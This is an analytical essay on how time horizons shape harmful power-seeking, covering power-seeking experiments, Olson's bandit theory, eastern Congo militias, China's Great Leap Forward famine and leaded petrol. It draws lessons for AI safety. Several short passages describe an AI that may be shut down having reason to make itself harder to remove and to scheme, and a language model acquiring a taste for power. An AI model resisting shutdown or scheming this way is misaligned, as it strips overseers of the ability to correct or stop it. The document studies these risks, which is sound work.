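Maner and Mead found that most leaders acted in the group's interest. Even leaders with a strong desire for dominance did so when their position was secure or when the group was competing against a rival group. Leaders who mainly wanted admiration, a desire the researchers measured separately, helped the skilled member even when their position was at risk.

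These results fit the rivalry explanation best, but they don't rule out the others. A leader who lost the role would lose control over the payments, so she had a financial reason to keep it. She might also have enjoyed being in charge. Either way, her horizon was very short, since the position would end with the session, and she still sacrificed the group's performance to keep it.

This evidence is less secure than the evidence that people will pay for power. The effect depends on a combination of personality and circumstances, and such combinations are easy to find by chance in small samples. Several later experiments found the same pattern. Mead and Maner report in *On keeping your enemies close* that insecure leaders with a strong desire for dominance chose to stay near a skilled subordinate. When these leaders arranged the seats, they sat about 5 inches away, compared with about 25 inches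 in a group of equals. But the later experiments come from the same laboratory and use similar methods, so they add less support than an independent replication would.

### How far the experiments reach

The stakes in all of this research were tiny. In the six-country experiment, people who wanted power would give up an average of about 14 pence for it. We can't infer from this what they would risk for real authority, which could appeal to them far more or frighten them off.

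The differences between people also matter more than the averages. In the two experiments on power over strangers, between 40% and 50% of participants would pay nothing for it. But people who want power are more likely to apply for positions that carry it, so those who hold such positions probably want it more than most people do. A desire for power that only a quarter of people have could still be common among managers and politicians.

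### What intrinsic power-seeking means for the comparison with AI

People with all sorts of aims have sought power. If they did so mainly because they enjoy it, this history shows only that humans like power, and it is weaker evidence for the classic argument about instrumental power-seeking than it seems. An AI system that doesn't like power might behave quite differently.

The experiments don't establish that human power-seeking is mainly intrinsic. They had to make power useless to detect the intrinsic motive, so they can't compare its strength with that of instrumental motives. Gomez-Martinez and Herz acknowledge this limitation in their own study. The 39.8% of their participants who would pay nothing for useless power might well seek power that benefited them. Real ambition probably has mixed motives, so the human record supports the instrumental theory, but less strongly than it first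 appears to.

Maner and Case argue that people evolved a desire for high rank because rank gave their ancestors more food and mates, and so more descendants. If they are right, people now want rank for its own sake, and this desire is indirect evidence that power is useful, at least for reproduction in a social species. It is not evidence that an agent would conclude by reasoning that power is useful and seek it for that reason. The closest parallel in AI would be a system that was repeatedly rewarded in training for gaining control and came to want control even where it had no use.

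A language model might also learn to want power for its own sake from human writing, even if training never rewarded it for gaining power. If it did, short-term goals would offer little protection. Pikulina and Tergiman's participants paid to set the earnings of a stranger whose identity they never learned, though they had nothing to gain from it later. But human writing also comes from people who don't care for power, including some who would pay to let someone else decide.

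## Rulers who may soon lose power

The insecure leaders in Maner and Mead's experiments could do little harm beyond spoiling a group puzzle, but a head of state who fears losing power can confiscate farms, print money and refuse to pay his debts. The economist Mancur Olson argued that such a ruler is more dangerous to his people than an equally selfish one who is sure of staying, because the secure ruler wants them to keep producing things he can tax.

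In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, Olson (1993) took the idea from an account of China in the 1920s, when warlords controlled much of the country. They taxed their territories heavily and kept much of the money. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, also used his army against bandits and defeated a large band led by a man known as White Wolf. Most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred him to the bandits, even though the bandits robbed them and left, while Feng robbed them continually.

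Olson explains that a "roving bandit" gains nothing by leaving a cow in the field, because the next bandit will take it. Where all bandits steal like this, people stop raising cows. A "stationary bandit", who settles down and keeps the others out, can take part of what people produce every year, and people still have a reason to work because they keep the rest. He also has a reason to spend money on his victims. If he takes a third of all income in tax, a dollar spent on guards or roads pays for itself once it raises people's income by three dollars.

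An autocrat has these reasons only while he expects to stay in power. If he cares only about the next year, he gains by seizing anything worth more than the tax it would bring in that year, and so behaves like a roving bandit. Olson thought this gave people good reason to sincerely wish their king a long life. A king who cares about his heirs also plans beyond his own death, which Olson thought helped to explain why so many societies accepted hereditary rule even though a king's son is very unlikely to be the best person for the job.

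### When plunder pays better than tax

Suppose a village produces 100 units of grain a year. Its ruler can take all of it now, which leaves the villagers nothing to plant and ends production, or he can take 30 units a year for as long as he rules.

His choice depends on two numbers. One is his yearly discount factor, d, which is the weight he gives to next year's income compared with this year's. The other is p, his chance of still being in power a year from now. If both stay the same from year to year, the 30 he would collect next year is worth 30 × d × p to him today, and the whole stream is worth:

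30 + 30dp + 30(dp)² + … = 30 / (1 − dp)

This is more than 100 only if dp is greater than 0.7. Here are three rulers:

| Ruler | Discount factor (d) | Chance of staying (p) | dp | Value of taxing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient and secure | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.855 | 207 | Tax |
| Patient but insecure | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 70 | Take everything |
| Impatient but secure | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 70 | Take everything |

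By taking everything, the patient but insecure ruler gets 100 instead of a prospect worth 70. He gains only 30, while the villagers lose all their future harvests.

The threshold is one minus the share the ruler can take without stopping production. If the villagers would keep working under a tax of 50, he would prefer to tax them whenever dp was above 0.5.

If rulers discounted future money as steeply as people do in the money questionnaires, plunder would be very common. A ruler who discounted like the control group in Kirby's study would value the tax from this year and the next forty at about 55 in total, even if he were certain to collect it all, so he would take the 100. Rulers would probably be more patient than this, though, because the sums are so large.

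The example also assumes that the villagers trust him. Olson points out that an autocrat cannot make a binding promise to leave people's property alone, because no court can overrule him. If the villagers expect him to break his word, they will invest less, so even a ruler who plans to stay may have less to tax.

### Tenure and property rights

Olson and three colleagues later looked for this pattern in data on real governments, in *Property and Contract Rights in Autocracies and Democracies* (Clague, Keefer and colleagues, 1996). They could not observe how long each autocrat expected to last, so they used the number of years he had already been in power. They justified this with figures on coups from 1948 to 1982, when an autocrat faced a 32% chance of a coup attempt in his first year, 20% in his second, and below 10% in most years after the sixth. If every attempt succeeded, a first-year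 ruler would have a 68% chance of staying in power, and in the village example he would take everything however patient he was.

The researchers used six measures of how safe property and contracts were, with data from 1969 to 1990. Two were country ratings that firms sold to foreign investors, covering risks such as expropriation. A third was bankers' opinion of whether the government would repay its debts. The other three were the currency's loss of value, the gap between official and black-market exchange rates, and the share of a country's money that people kept in banks. People hold more cash when they fear that the government will seize their deposits or that courts will not make the bank pay.

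Autocrats who had ruled for longer did better on all six measures, after controlling for income and the date, but the difference was statistically significant on only three. The effects were modest. For a country with an income of $2,500 per person in 1980, the predicted investor rating is 16.7 out of 50 under an autocrat in his second year and 20.1 under one in his twenty-fifth. The predicted credit rating rises from about 38 to 44 out of 100, and the predicted share of money in banks hardly changes.

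Countries with frequent coups may have insecure property for some other reason, such as ethnic conflict. Clague and colleagues therefore also compared each country with itself at different times. Five of the six measures improved significantly as an autocrat's rule went on.

In the same test, a leader's time in office made little difference in democracies, where only one measure improved significantly. Presidents and prime ministers often have short horizons, but courts and legislatures stop them from seizing property. Some autocrats faced a legislature with a little real power, and for them only one of the six links with time in office was significant. So a ruler's horizon seems to matter most when nobody can restrain him.

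Tenure could also be a result of good government. An autocrat who protects property may make the country richer and so stay in power longer, or a talented politician may be good at both governing and keeping power. Clague and colleagues reasoned that if good policy led to long tenure, tenure a year later should predict property rights better than tenure a year earlier. It did not, but this is weak evidence, because the two figures always differ by two years during any one reign. To allow for talent, they added each autocrat's eventual total time in power to the analysis. His time in power so far still had the expected effect on five of the six measures, though only three of these effects were significant. They also tried to predict tenure from a ruler's age when he took over and how long his predecessor had lasted, but the results were mixed and very imprecise.

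### Armed groups in eastern Congo

Stronger evidence would come from an event that changed what armed men could gain by staying, for reasons unrelated to their own behavior. The eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo has had several such events. Since the 1990s, dozens of armed groups have controlled villages and mines there, and national army units have often done much the same.

In *On the Origins of the State* (2018), Sánchez de la Sierra reconstructed the history of 239 villages and 411 mining sites year by year from 1995. His surveyors spent a week in each village, interviewing households and training local experts to compile its history. He then studied two sudden rises in mineral prices.

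The first price rise was in coltan, an ore used in electronics. In early 2000, Sony announced a new PlayStation for Christmas, and the price of coltan rose from 90 to 590 dollars a kilogram before crashing at the end of the year. Coltan is bulky, and porters carry it out of the mines in bags of up to 75 kilograms, so an armed man on the path can see it and tax it. When the price rose, armed groups settled at coltan mines, especially those near airstrips. They charged customs on the ore and protected the miners, but they also fought over the mines. The share of coltan areas that suffered an attack rose by 65 percentage points in 2000, compared with 25 in gold areas.

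The price of gold rose sharply after 2006. A miner may find only a few grams in a day and can easily hide them, so a customs post at the mine would collect little. Armed groups settled instead in the villages where miners' families lived and spent their money. They sold work permits and taxed market stalls, and some set up offices to track payments.

Settling down gave all these rulers a reason to tax, but villagers gained from only some of them. Sánchez de la Sierra measured villagers' welfare by how many cattle households bought, how many weddings the village held and how many people moved in. On this index, villages scored 0.24 standard deviations higher when a local or regional militia controlled them and 0.32 higher under army units, but no higher under groups with foreign backing or leadership. Because armed groups might choose villages that are already doing well, he also used a 2003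 peace agreement that made many groups leave. He again found a gain from militias and no reliable gain from the foreign-linked groups. He attributes the difference to the rulers' aims, saying that militias and soldiers cared somewhat about the population.

Rising prices are an imperfect test of time horizons, because a more valuable mine also attracts rivals who may drive the current group out. *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence* (Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, including Sánchez de la Sierra, 2024) makes this point and offers a more direct test.

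From 2005, a Rwandan rebel group called the FDLR controlled most of the villages in Basile, a remote district. It taxed each household about 65 dollars a year and ran courts. Attacks on these villages were half as common as elsewhere. In 2009, the Congolese army and the United Nations sent 30,000 troops against at most 4,000 FDLR fighters. The Congolese government had agreed to the operation as a concession to Rwanda over a conflict in another province, not because of how the rebels treated Basile. The rebels left the villages without a fight and moved into the nearby forest. The army took over the taxes but was spread too thinly to keep the villages safe.

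The rebels then began to raid the people they had once protected. The chance that they would attack a given village in a given year rose by 24 percentage points from 7%. The share of villages with a kidnapping each year rose by 23 points from 6%. Raiders often kidnapped men to make them carry the stolen goods. The raids went on for four or five years, until the army controlled the area more firmly and the rebels moved away. One villager told the researchers that armed men who do not hold a village for long prefer to pillage because "there is nothing for them to save".

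An average raid brought the rebels about $5,465 in goods, while taxing a village brought in about $1,490 a month. Henn and colleagues conclude that a group had reason to tax a village if it expected to keep it for more than 3.7 months, and to pillage it otherwise. This threshold is much shorter than the one in the village example, partly because a raid took much less than the village produced in a year.

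The evidence is mostly against revenge as the motive. The raiders tended to choose richer households and did not single out officials or the relatives of chiefs. In interviews, 22 of the fighters described 51 attacks, and the motive in 42 of them was theft. Attacks rose only in villages that the rebels could no longer tax regularly. If the rebels had just been robbing anyone they could to make up for lost income, attacks should have risen everywhere.

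I find this the most convincing evidence for Olson's argument, because the raiders were the same men who had collected the taxes. They had lost their claim on the villages' future income, but nothing suggests that they had become less patient.

Despite the raids, households lost less to armed men after the operation than before it. The army's informal taxes were lower than the rebels' had been, and total losses, including stolen goods, fell from 68 dollars a year to about 44. But violence, including rape, increased.

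How the rebels lost their villages also affected how much violence they committed. Under the 2003 peace agreement, several groups gave up territory in return for places in the army. The share of affected villages that suffered violence fell from 30% to under 10%. Men who expected an army salary had less reason to loot a village before leaving. But the number of armed groups grew in the following years, probably in part because others learned that rebellion could earn them a position.

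### Secure rulers who plunder and kill

Long-lasting autocrats have also done enormous harm. Olson's theory allows for much of this, since it predicts that a secure ruler will set taxes to bring in the most money. Olson notes that rulers spend this money mainly on armies, prestige and conquest, and that Stalin took a larger share of his country's output for these than almost anyone before him. He also accepts that a determined autocrat can stay in power while inflicting terrible suffering, because each subject has little to gain from being the first to rebel.

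The theory explains less well why some rulers destroyed their own tax base. Mao Zedong was not about to lose power when his policies led to mass starvation in China. A secure, patient ruler can still be badly wrong about what will raise production, or may want something else more than revenue.

Even in theory, a long horizon protects people only if the ruler needs them. In the village example, he spares the harvest because the villagers will plant the next one. If he could bring in other workers, or farm the land with machines, he could drive the villagers out and collect 100 every year. The more patient he was, the more attractive that would be. Olson's argument therefore gives much less reason to expect restraint from an agent that can do without people's labour.

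### What a ruler does about his own insecurity

The village example treats the chance of staying in power as fixed, but rulers can change it. Two rulers in the table take everything from the village, but their reasons for wanting more security are completely different.

The patient but insecure ruler has a 60% chance of surviving each year. If he could raise it to 90%, taxing the village would be worth 207 to him instead of 70, and he would stop wanting to plunder it. Since plunder would get him 100, the extra security is worth up to 107 to him, which is more than the village produces in a year. He might spend that on secret police, or have his rivals shot. The impatient ruler would still plunder the village even if he were certain to stay forever, because taxing it would be worth only 75 to him. More security would therefore be useless to him unless he wanted power for its own sake.

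Clague and colleagues describe the same incentive. An insecure autocrat places a high value on immediate money because he can use it to strengthen his forces and pay the allies he depends on. Some of the plunder in their data may therefore come from rulers who care a great deal about the future and are trying to stay in power. Clague and colleagues add that such rulers sometimes succeed, which would make the link between long tenure and secure property look weaker than it is.

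Olson uses "time horizon" to cover both caring little about the future and being unlikely to reach it. An AI system that has long-term goals but may soon be shut down by its developer is like a ruler who cares about the future but may soon lose power, and it has the same reason to make itself harder to remove. Training a system to care only about near-term results, if that worked, would remove most of its reason to scheme slowly and carefully.

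A short time horizon would also remove a reason for restraint. An agent that cared only about this week's results could use up a company's savings or its customers' trust to achieve them without losing anything it valued.

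## The Great Leap Forward

Mao Zedong was secure in power when he launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958, a campaign to industrialise China rapidly. The famine that followed killed more people than any other in history. People at different levels of the government had different time horizons. The party wanted a communist society but set no date for it, Mao had a plan for the next fifteen years or so, and local officials wanted a promotion, or at least to survive the next purge. An AI system with nearer goals might be much safer if the distant ideal caused the famine, but a short goal horizon is little protection if the nearer aims caused it.

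### From a purge to a famine

In 1957 Mao invited criticism of the party and received far more than he expected. Starting that June, the party branded nearly half a million people, many of them local officials, as "rightists" and punished them severely, often by firing them or sending them to labour camps. According to *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025), the main reason for the label was criticism of official policy, especially on grain.

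The officials who had kept their jobs then had to carry out the Leap, which aimed to catch up with or overtake Britain in fifteen years. In *Great Leap into Famine*, Ó Gráda (2011) thinks real progress since 1949 had made China's leaders falsely confident that the economy could grow much faster.

Industry needed grain, which the state fed to city workers and traded abroad for machinery. By then the state controlled the whole food supply. Peasants worked without wages on collective farms called communes and ate in communal kitchens. The government banned private stores of grain and stopped peasants from moving elsewhere.

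Local officials competed to announce record harvests, known as "satellites". According to estimates cited by He and Wu, the reported national harvest exceeded the real one by 88% in 1958 and 59% in 1959. The central government told officials to collect 80 to 90% of any surplus, so exaggerated reports increased the amount of grain the state took. Suppose a village harvests 100 tonnes and needs 70 for food and seed. If its leaders report the truth and the state takes 85% of the surplus, the village hands over 25.5 tonnes and keeps 74.5. If they report 120 tonnes, the surplus on paper is 50, the state takes 42.5, and the village keeps only 57.5.

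By official figures, collections peaked at just under 30% of output, less than the reports implied. But the state took 40% more grain in 1959 than in 1957, while output fell by 13%. When villages could not deliver, officials accused them of hiding grain, searched their homes and withheld their rations.

In July 1959 the party's leaders met at the mountain resort of Lushan, where the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Leap. According to Ó Gráda, Peng objected more to the waste and disorder of its first phase than to hunger, but he was the only senior leader known to have raised the possibility of famine. Others did not believe him, or blamed any shortage on lax enforcement of the collective system. Mao dismissed him, and the party turned on people who shared his doubts. In Anhui province it purged a deputy governor who had heard rumours of famine and disagreed with the province's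 radical leader. That autumn the state took a larger share of the harvest than it had the year before.

Village stores ran out early in 1960, and deaths peaked that spring. The government began to respond systematically only in the summer. In October, reports of mass starvation in Xinyang, in Henan province, visibly shook Mao. In 1961 the government sent large amounts of grain to the countryside, used up 30 million tonnes of reserves and began to import more grain than it exported. In January 1962, more than 7,000 party members met in Beijing to discuss the disaster (Torigian 2026).

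### How many people died

Estimates of the death toll differ by a factor of almost three. The demographer Ansley Coale put it at 16.5 million in 1981, and Judith Banister put it at 30 million in 1987. Cao Shuji, who worked from local histories, estimated 32.5 million in 2005. The journalist Yang Jisheng estimated 36 million in his 2008 book *Tombstone*, and the historian Frank Dikötter put the toll at at least 45 million in 2010.

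Ó Gráda puts specialist demographers' estimates of the death toll between 18 and 32.5 million. He doubts Dikötter's figure of 45 million, which Dikötter reached by raising Cao's estimate by about half because party archives and local histories disagree. The toll also depends heavily on how many deaths are considered normal. Dikötter assumes 10 per thousand people a year, which Ó Gráda finds implausibly low because the rate was probably about 25 just after the revolution. In a country of about 650 million, raising the normal rate by one per thousand lowers a three-year toll by about two million. A review in the London Review of Books describes 45 million as about 10 million above most experts' estimates but "not preposterous".

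On any of these estimates, the famine killed well over ten million people. Nearly all the dead were in the countryside. In Anhui the urban death rate rose 3.6-fold, while the rural rate rose almost eightfold. Most victims starved, whereas disease causes most deaths in most famines. Local officials also beat and tortured people to death, though Ó Gráda considers Dikötter's figure of at least 2.5 million such deaths a weakly supported guess.

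### Officials who wanted promotion

In *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, Kung and Chen (2011) asked why some provinces gave up so much more grain than others. They suspected that provincial leaders' careers mattered more than their beliefs, and measured each leader's career prospects by his rank in the party's Central Committee.

The committee had full and alternate members, and above it was the Politburo, with about 20 people. *Displays of Loyalty* (Farley, 2011) summarises why alternate members had more to gain than full members from showing zeal by delivering grain. Most Politburo members had founded the party or fought in its early campaigns, so a full member without that history had little chance of joining them. An alternate member could realistically hope to become a full member, which brought much more status and patronage.

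Kung and Chen found that excess grain collection was about 3% higher in provinces run by alternate members. These provinces also had about 1.11 more excess deaths per thousand people. In a province of 30 million, that is about 33,000 extra deaths a year. Kung and Chen calculated that rank alone could explain 16.83% of the excess death rate.

The paper behind these numbers may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable, according to an *Expression of Concern* (2023) from the editors of the American Political Science Review, which published it. The possible errors include wrongly compiled or calculated indicators and inaccurate descriptions of some of the statistical models. Nobody can settle the matter by repeating the analysis, because the original data are unavailable.

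*The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung, 2014) used a different method to study the same question, comparing alternate and full members who ranked close to the line between the two groups. The difference in grain collection near that line was three times the average difference between the groups. This is what one would expect if officials tried hardest when promotion was nearest, but it isn't an independent replication, because Kung was one of the two researchers behind the earlier work.

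Better evidence for short-term motives comes from He and Wu, who studied fear instead of ambition. They found the number of people purged in 1957 and 1958 in 1,389 counties, mostly from official local histories, and compared it with grain collection and death rates during the Leap. They counted a county as over-collected if it kept less than 165 kilograms of grain per person for the year, roughly a subsistence ration. Going from 55 purge victims to 226, which takes a county from the bottom quarter to the top quarter, raised the probability of over-collection by 11 percentage points and the predicted death rate in a famine year from 26 to 28 per thousand. Officials in heavily purged counties were also more likely to have exaggerated their harvests.

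Counties with many purge victims might have differed in other ways, so He and Wu also compared counties that the communists had captured at slightly different times in the civil war. Those captured later had more purge victims and more famine deaths. The effect is small compared with the whole famine, but censorship of the local histories may have hidden some of the effect.

### Why regions with more grain starved more

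In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) calculated that after the state took its share of the 1959 harvest, the countryside had enough left for about 2,329 calories per person per day. They put the minimum for survival at 804, and the amount needed for heavy work and healthy children at 1,871. If these figures are right, rural China as a whole had enough food, and people starved because it was in the wrong places.

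Death rates were higher in provinces that produced more grain per person, but only in the famine years. Because officials had falsified harvest figures, Meng and colleagues estimated each province's output from its weather, soil, land area and rural population, using the relationship between these and harvests in other years. They also checked 511 counties in the 1990 census and found that those with good natural conditions for grain had unusually few survivors born around the famine.

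They attribute this to grain quotas that the state fixed in advance for each region and could not adjust in time. Checking a harvest often took more than a year, so planners worked from figures at least two years old. They aimed to take everything above what a region needed, which meant taking a larger share from productive regions. In Meng and colleagues' example, two farming regions and a city each need 100 tonnes of food. The planners expect a poor harvest one year in five and set quotas that would give each place the same amount on average.

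| Tonnes of grain | Productive region | Less productive region |
|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 250 | 170 |
| Poor harvest, 20% lower | 200 | 136 |
| Fixed quota | 106 | 29 |
| Left after a normal harvest | 144 | 141 |
| Left after a poor harvest | 94 | 107 |

Even in the poor year, the two regions grow 336 tonnes of food, more than the 300 their people need. But the more productive region loses 50 tonnes of output, while the other loses only 34. Because neither quota changes, the more productive region is the only one that goes hungry.

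Meng and colleagues compared each province's harvest with their estimate of what planners would have expected. Death rates rose as the gap grew. The researchers attribute 32 to 43% of the famine's deaths to inflexible quotas.

The calorie figures are open to doubt. Ó Gráda points out that official output data may still contain some of the Leap's exaggeration, and may refer to unhusked grain, in which case there was much less food to spare. He also reports that the famine was worst in China's poorest regions. This can be consistent with the theory, since a region can grow a lot of grain and still be poor. County data from He and Wu fit the theory less well. In their analysis, counties with more grain per person were somewhat less likely to fall below subsistence during the Leap, and the link with deaths was too weak to distinguish from chance. But they included grain output only as a control,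 so this was not a direct test.

### How the two explanations fit together

Political zeal and grain productivity are competing explanations for why the famine was worse in some regions than in others. Meng and colleagues combined five signs of political zeal into one index, including the scale of the 1957 purge and growth in steel production. Productivity predicted famine deaths far better than the index did. They also found that the more productive provinces were, if anything, less zealous, so officials' ambition could not explain why those provinces starved. Among counties, however, He and Wu found that higher grain productivity went with more purge victims per person. Politics may therefore account for some of productivity's apparent effect.

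The two causes of the famine worked together, though. Exaggerated reports raised the quotas, and slow, rigid planning kept them high after the harvest had failed. Fear also made the planning worse. The purge removed statisticians who might have corrected the figures, and Mao and his followers refused to believe local leaders who reported low output. Planners also had a reason to prefer fixed quotas, because local officials had under-reported output to keep grain and over-reported it to impress. Meng and colleagues consider their account a complement to Kung and Chen's, but the two percentages can't simply be added, because they come from different models and may count some of the same deaths.

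### Which horizon did the damage

The communist ideal was arguably essential to the famine. A ruler who wanted only revenue would have kept his peasants alive to grow the next crop. The party instead abolished private plots, markets and home cooking, partly because it believed in collective life, and so removed the ordinary ways hungry people cope. Once the government relaxed these rules, peasants survived on strips of sweet potatoes and black-market food. The ideal also helped leaders explain away bad news, as they did at Lushan. Meng and colleagues note that over 60% of famine deaths in the twentieth century occurred in centrally planned economies, including those in the Soviet famine of 1932 to 1933.

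The party held the same ideal before and after the famine. It also kept much the same quota system after 1961, but it took a far smaller share of the harvest, about 10% by 1965, and there was no further famine. Mao kept the goal too, but in January 1961 he told the Central Committee that building socialism should take half a century. This suggests that the deadline did more harm than the ideal, since a government willing to wait fifty years for the same society would have had less reason to take so much grain at once.

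The first evidence for short-term motives is the difference between provinces. Death rates rose by about 30 per thousand in Anhui and Sichuan but only modestly in Jiangxi and Shanxi, although all four had the same ideal, leader and fifteen-year target. The officials who sent false harvest reports were protecting themselves over the next year or two. Mao's plan did not call for false reports, and someone who cared only about overtaking Britain would have wanted accurate figures and workers strong enough to farm.

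The longer aims may still have been necessary for a famine in either Anhui or Jiangxi, but they cannot explain why Anhui did worse, because all the provinces shared them. Officials inflated harvest figures because Mao rewarded high figures and punished doubt. Some people would probably have starved even if officials had been honest. If rigid quotas caused 32 to 43% of 30 million deaths, they killed about 10 to 13 million people. Planners could have made the mistake of setting such quotas even with truthful reports from two years earlier.

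The most plausible reading is that Mao's plan created the demand for grain and his subordinates hid the shortage out of fear and ambition. Far fewer people would have died if Mao had been more patient or his subordinates more honest. None of them had to care about anything a century away for this to happen, since the plan's goal was only fifteen years off.

A goal of that length was enough to cause tens of millions of deaths because of China's political and economic conditions. A committee of about seven men made nearly all decisions about grain, and Mao cut its meetings from twice a week to six a year. Critics had lost their jobs or their freedom. China was also among the poorest countries in the world, and Ó Gráda thinks the damage would have been much smaller if incomes had been twice as high.

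The famine did not lead to a permanent loss of human control. About 5% of the population died, and the party's leaders changed course while still in power. They had good reasons to, since the peasants grew the country's food and had been the party's main supporters.

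## Leaded petrol

Leaded petrol harmed people around the world for most of a century. This took only companies that wanted to sell more fuel and cars, whereas the famine in China took a government that nobody could overrule.

Car engines in the early 1920s were prone to "knock", in which fuel in the cylinder ignites at the wrong moment and wastes power. On 9 December 1921, Thomas Midgley's team at General Motors (GM) found that a few grams of a compound called tetraethyl lead would prevent knock in a gallon of petrol. Kovarik (2005) shows in *ETHYL*, a history drawn partly from company papers, that GM had also studied ethyl alcohol, which worked just as well when it made up 10 to 20% of the fuel. Midgley called alcohol "the fuel of the future" in an internal memo. But a penny's worth of lead treated a gallon, and GM could patent the use of lead in fuel, whereas anyone could distil alcohol.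 In March 1923 Midgley calculated that the additive could capture 20% of the petrol market and earn 3 cents a gallon, or about 36 million dollars a year.

### The warnings of the 1920s

Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and scientists warned about the additive before it went on sale. In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. One official wanted to run experiments, but the head of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year and suggested getting the data from industry. That December the Surgeon General asked the companies about safety. Midgley replied that they had given the question serious thought, but "no actual experimental data has been taken" (Rosner and Markowitz, *A 'Gift of God'?*). Leaded petrol went on sale on 1 February 1923.

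GM then paid a government agency, the Bureau of Mines, to test exhaust fumes on animals. In 1924 the Bureau agreed to publish nothing without the approval of the Ethyl Corporation, which GM and its partners had set up to sell the additive.

That October, five men died within days of each other at Standard Oil's plant in Bayway, New Jersey, where 49 workers made tetraethyl lead. Another 35 had tremors, hallucinations and other signs of severe poisoning. The day after the fifth death, the Bureau reported that leaded petrol posed no danger to the public. Alice Hamilton, a Harvard expert on industrial poisons, pointed out that the Bureau had kept its test animals in well-ventilated cages where lead dust could not build up. Midgley blamed the workers for being careless. He washed his hands in the additive in front of reporters, although he had taken a long holiday the year before to recover from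 lead poisoning.

New York, Philadelphia and many other places banned the fuel, and on 20 May 1925 the Surgeon General held a conference in Washington. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died in experiments. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. He thought companies should have to prove such a substance harmless before selling it. Most of the public health officials at the conference disagreed and thought it unfair to ban the additive without proof that it hurt people.

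Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of leading scientists spent seven months investigating. The committee relied on a study of 252 men. Of these, 134 drove or serviced cars that ran on leaded petrol, and none of those 134 could have done so for much more than two years. In January 1926 the committee found "no good grounds" for a ban, but it warned that even slight storage of lead in the body might eventually cause chronic disease, and it urged Congress to pay for further studies. Congress never did, and Ethyl paid for them instead.

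For the next four decades the leading authority on lead was Robert Kehoe, a professor in Cincinnati who was also Ethyl's medical director. Kehoe taught that some lead in the body was natural, and that it was harmless in adults below 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood. The review *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* puts the pre-industrial level at about 0.016 micrograms, so Kehoe's threshold was about 5,000 times the natural amount. American doctors now follow up any child with more than 3.5 micrograms per decilitre.

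### Why the companies could ignore the damage

The companies earned money immediately on every gallon they sold, while the harm came later and fell on strangers. A driver's engine ran more smoothly the day he filled up. Some of the lead from his exhaust settled in the street, where a child might breathe it in or swallow it. Years later the child might do slightly worse at school, and nobody could trace that back to one driver or one company.

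Even doctors who looked for the harm would have struggled to find it. Henderson told the 1925 conference that 999 in 1,000 ordinary physicians would fail to recognise mild poisoning from inhaled tetraethyl lead. Mielke (2018), in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, adds that before the 1940s nobody could measure lead in small enough quantities to understand its effects. Critics therefore had to prove harm that no instrument could yet detect, and sales continued in the meantime.

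Ethyl had little reason to expect that it would have to compensate its victims, but a company that did expect to might still have gone ahead. If it discounted future costs at 7% a year, 1,000 dollars owed in 50 years would count as 1,000 / 1.07⁵⁰, or about 34 dollars today.

GM could plan a long way ahead when its own business was at stake, so impatience alone doesn't explain all this. According to a 1936 DuPont report quoted by Kovarik, one important motive for the original research was the fear that petrol would run out or become too expensive in about 25 years. If GM could first make high-compression engines common, drivers could later switch them to alcohol. So at least one of the company's aims in developing leaded petrol extended about 25 years ahead, but it did nothing for children who lived near busy roads. A longer goal horizon would have helped them only if GM had also cared about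 them, or if the law had made it pay for the damage.

The case is therefore weak evidence that short horizons cause harm, but much better evidence that an agent can do harm lasting far longer than anything it cares about. In 1923 Irénée du Pont told a colleague to treat the additive like a war order, because every day saved was a day's advantage over possible competitors. Lead from petrol is still in city soil. How long an agent cares about the effects of its actions is independent of how long those effects last, so an agent with a long horizon can also have short-lived effects, as when a king builds a monument to last for ever and an earthquake destroys it soon afterwards.

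### Lost intelligence in the United States

In *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022) estimated how many IQ points Americans alive in 2015 had lost because of childhood lead exposure. They started with blood tests of 11,616 young children from national health surveys between 1976 and 2016. For 1940 to 1975, when there were no such surveys, they estimated children's blood lead from the amount of leaded petrol the country used each year. They then applied published figures for how many IQ points a child loses at each level of blood lead, and added up the losses.

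The total loss was 824 million IQ points, or 2.6 per person. People born between 1966 and 1970 lost 5.9 points on average. Those born between 1961 and 1975 made up a fifth of the population but accounted for about 42% of the loss.

The estimates for years before 1976 depend on the assumption that petrol affected blood lead in the same way then as later. The total leaves out everyone born before 1940 and everyone who had died by 2015. McFarland and colleagues think they probably underestimated the loss, because a blood test doesn't fully measure a child's exposure over the years.

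The loss of 824 million points was caused by all the lead in children's blood, including lead from paint and water pipes. McFarland and colleagues describe petrol as the dominant source from the 1940s until the late 1980s, so it probably caused most of the loss, but they do not calculate its share.

The best clue to that share is how much children's blood lead levels fell when countries removed lead from petrol. Kovarik reports that the average level in young American children fell from 16.5 micrograms per decilitre in the mid-1970s to 3.6 by 1996. Controls on lead paint also began in the 1970s, so the change in petrol cannot explain the whole fall. The change in Shanghai was faster. According to *Important steps to improve translation from medical research to health policy*, the city began to phase out leaded petrol in 1997, when 57.8% of children had more than 10 micrograms per decilitre,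 and a year later the figure was 25.7%. New paint and pipes could hardly have caused such a large drop in one year.

### Deaths from heart disease

Lead also damages the heart and blood vessels. Bjorn Larsen and Ernesto Sánchez-Triana estimated in 2023 that lead exposure caused about 5.5 million deaths from cardiovascular disease in 2019. Healio (2023) gives their 95% interval as 2.3 to 8.3 million.

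The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) had earlier estimated 850,000 deaths for the same year. WYSO's *A new study says the global toll of lead exposure is even* (2023) explains that IHME had counted only deaths from high blood pressure caused by lead. Larsen and Sánchez-Triana included other effects, such as hardening of the arteries, using a model built on American data and extended to the rest of the world. If their estimate is right, lead causes more than a quarter of the world's nearly 20 million cardiovascular deaths a year. Michael Brauer, who led IHME's work on lead, questioned the estimate.

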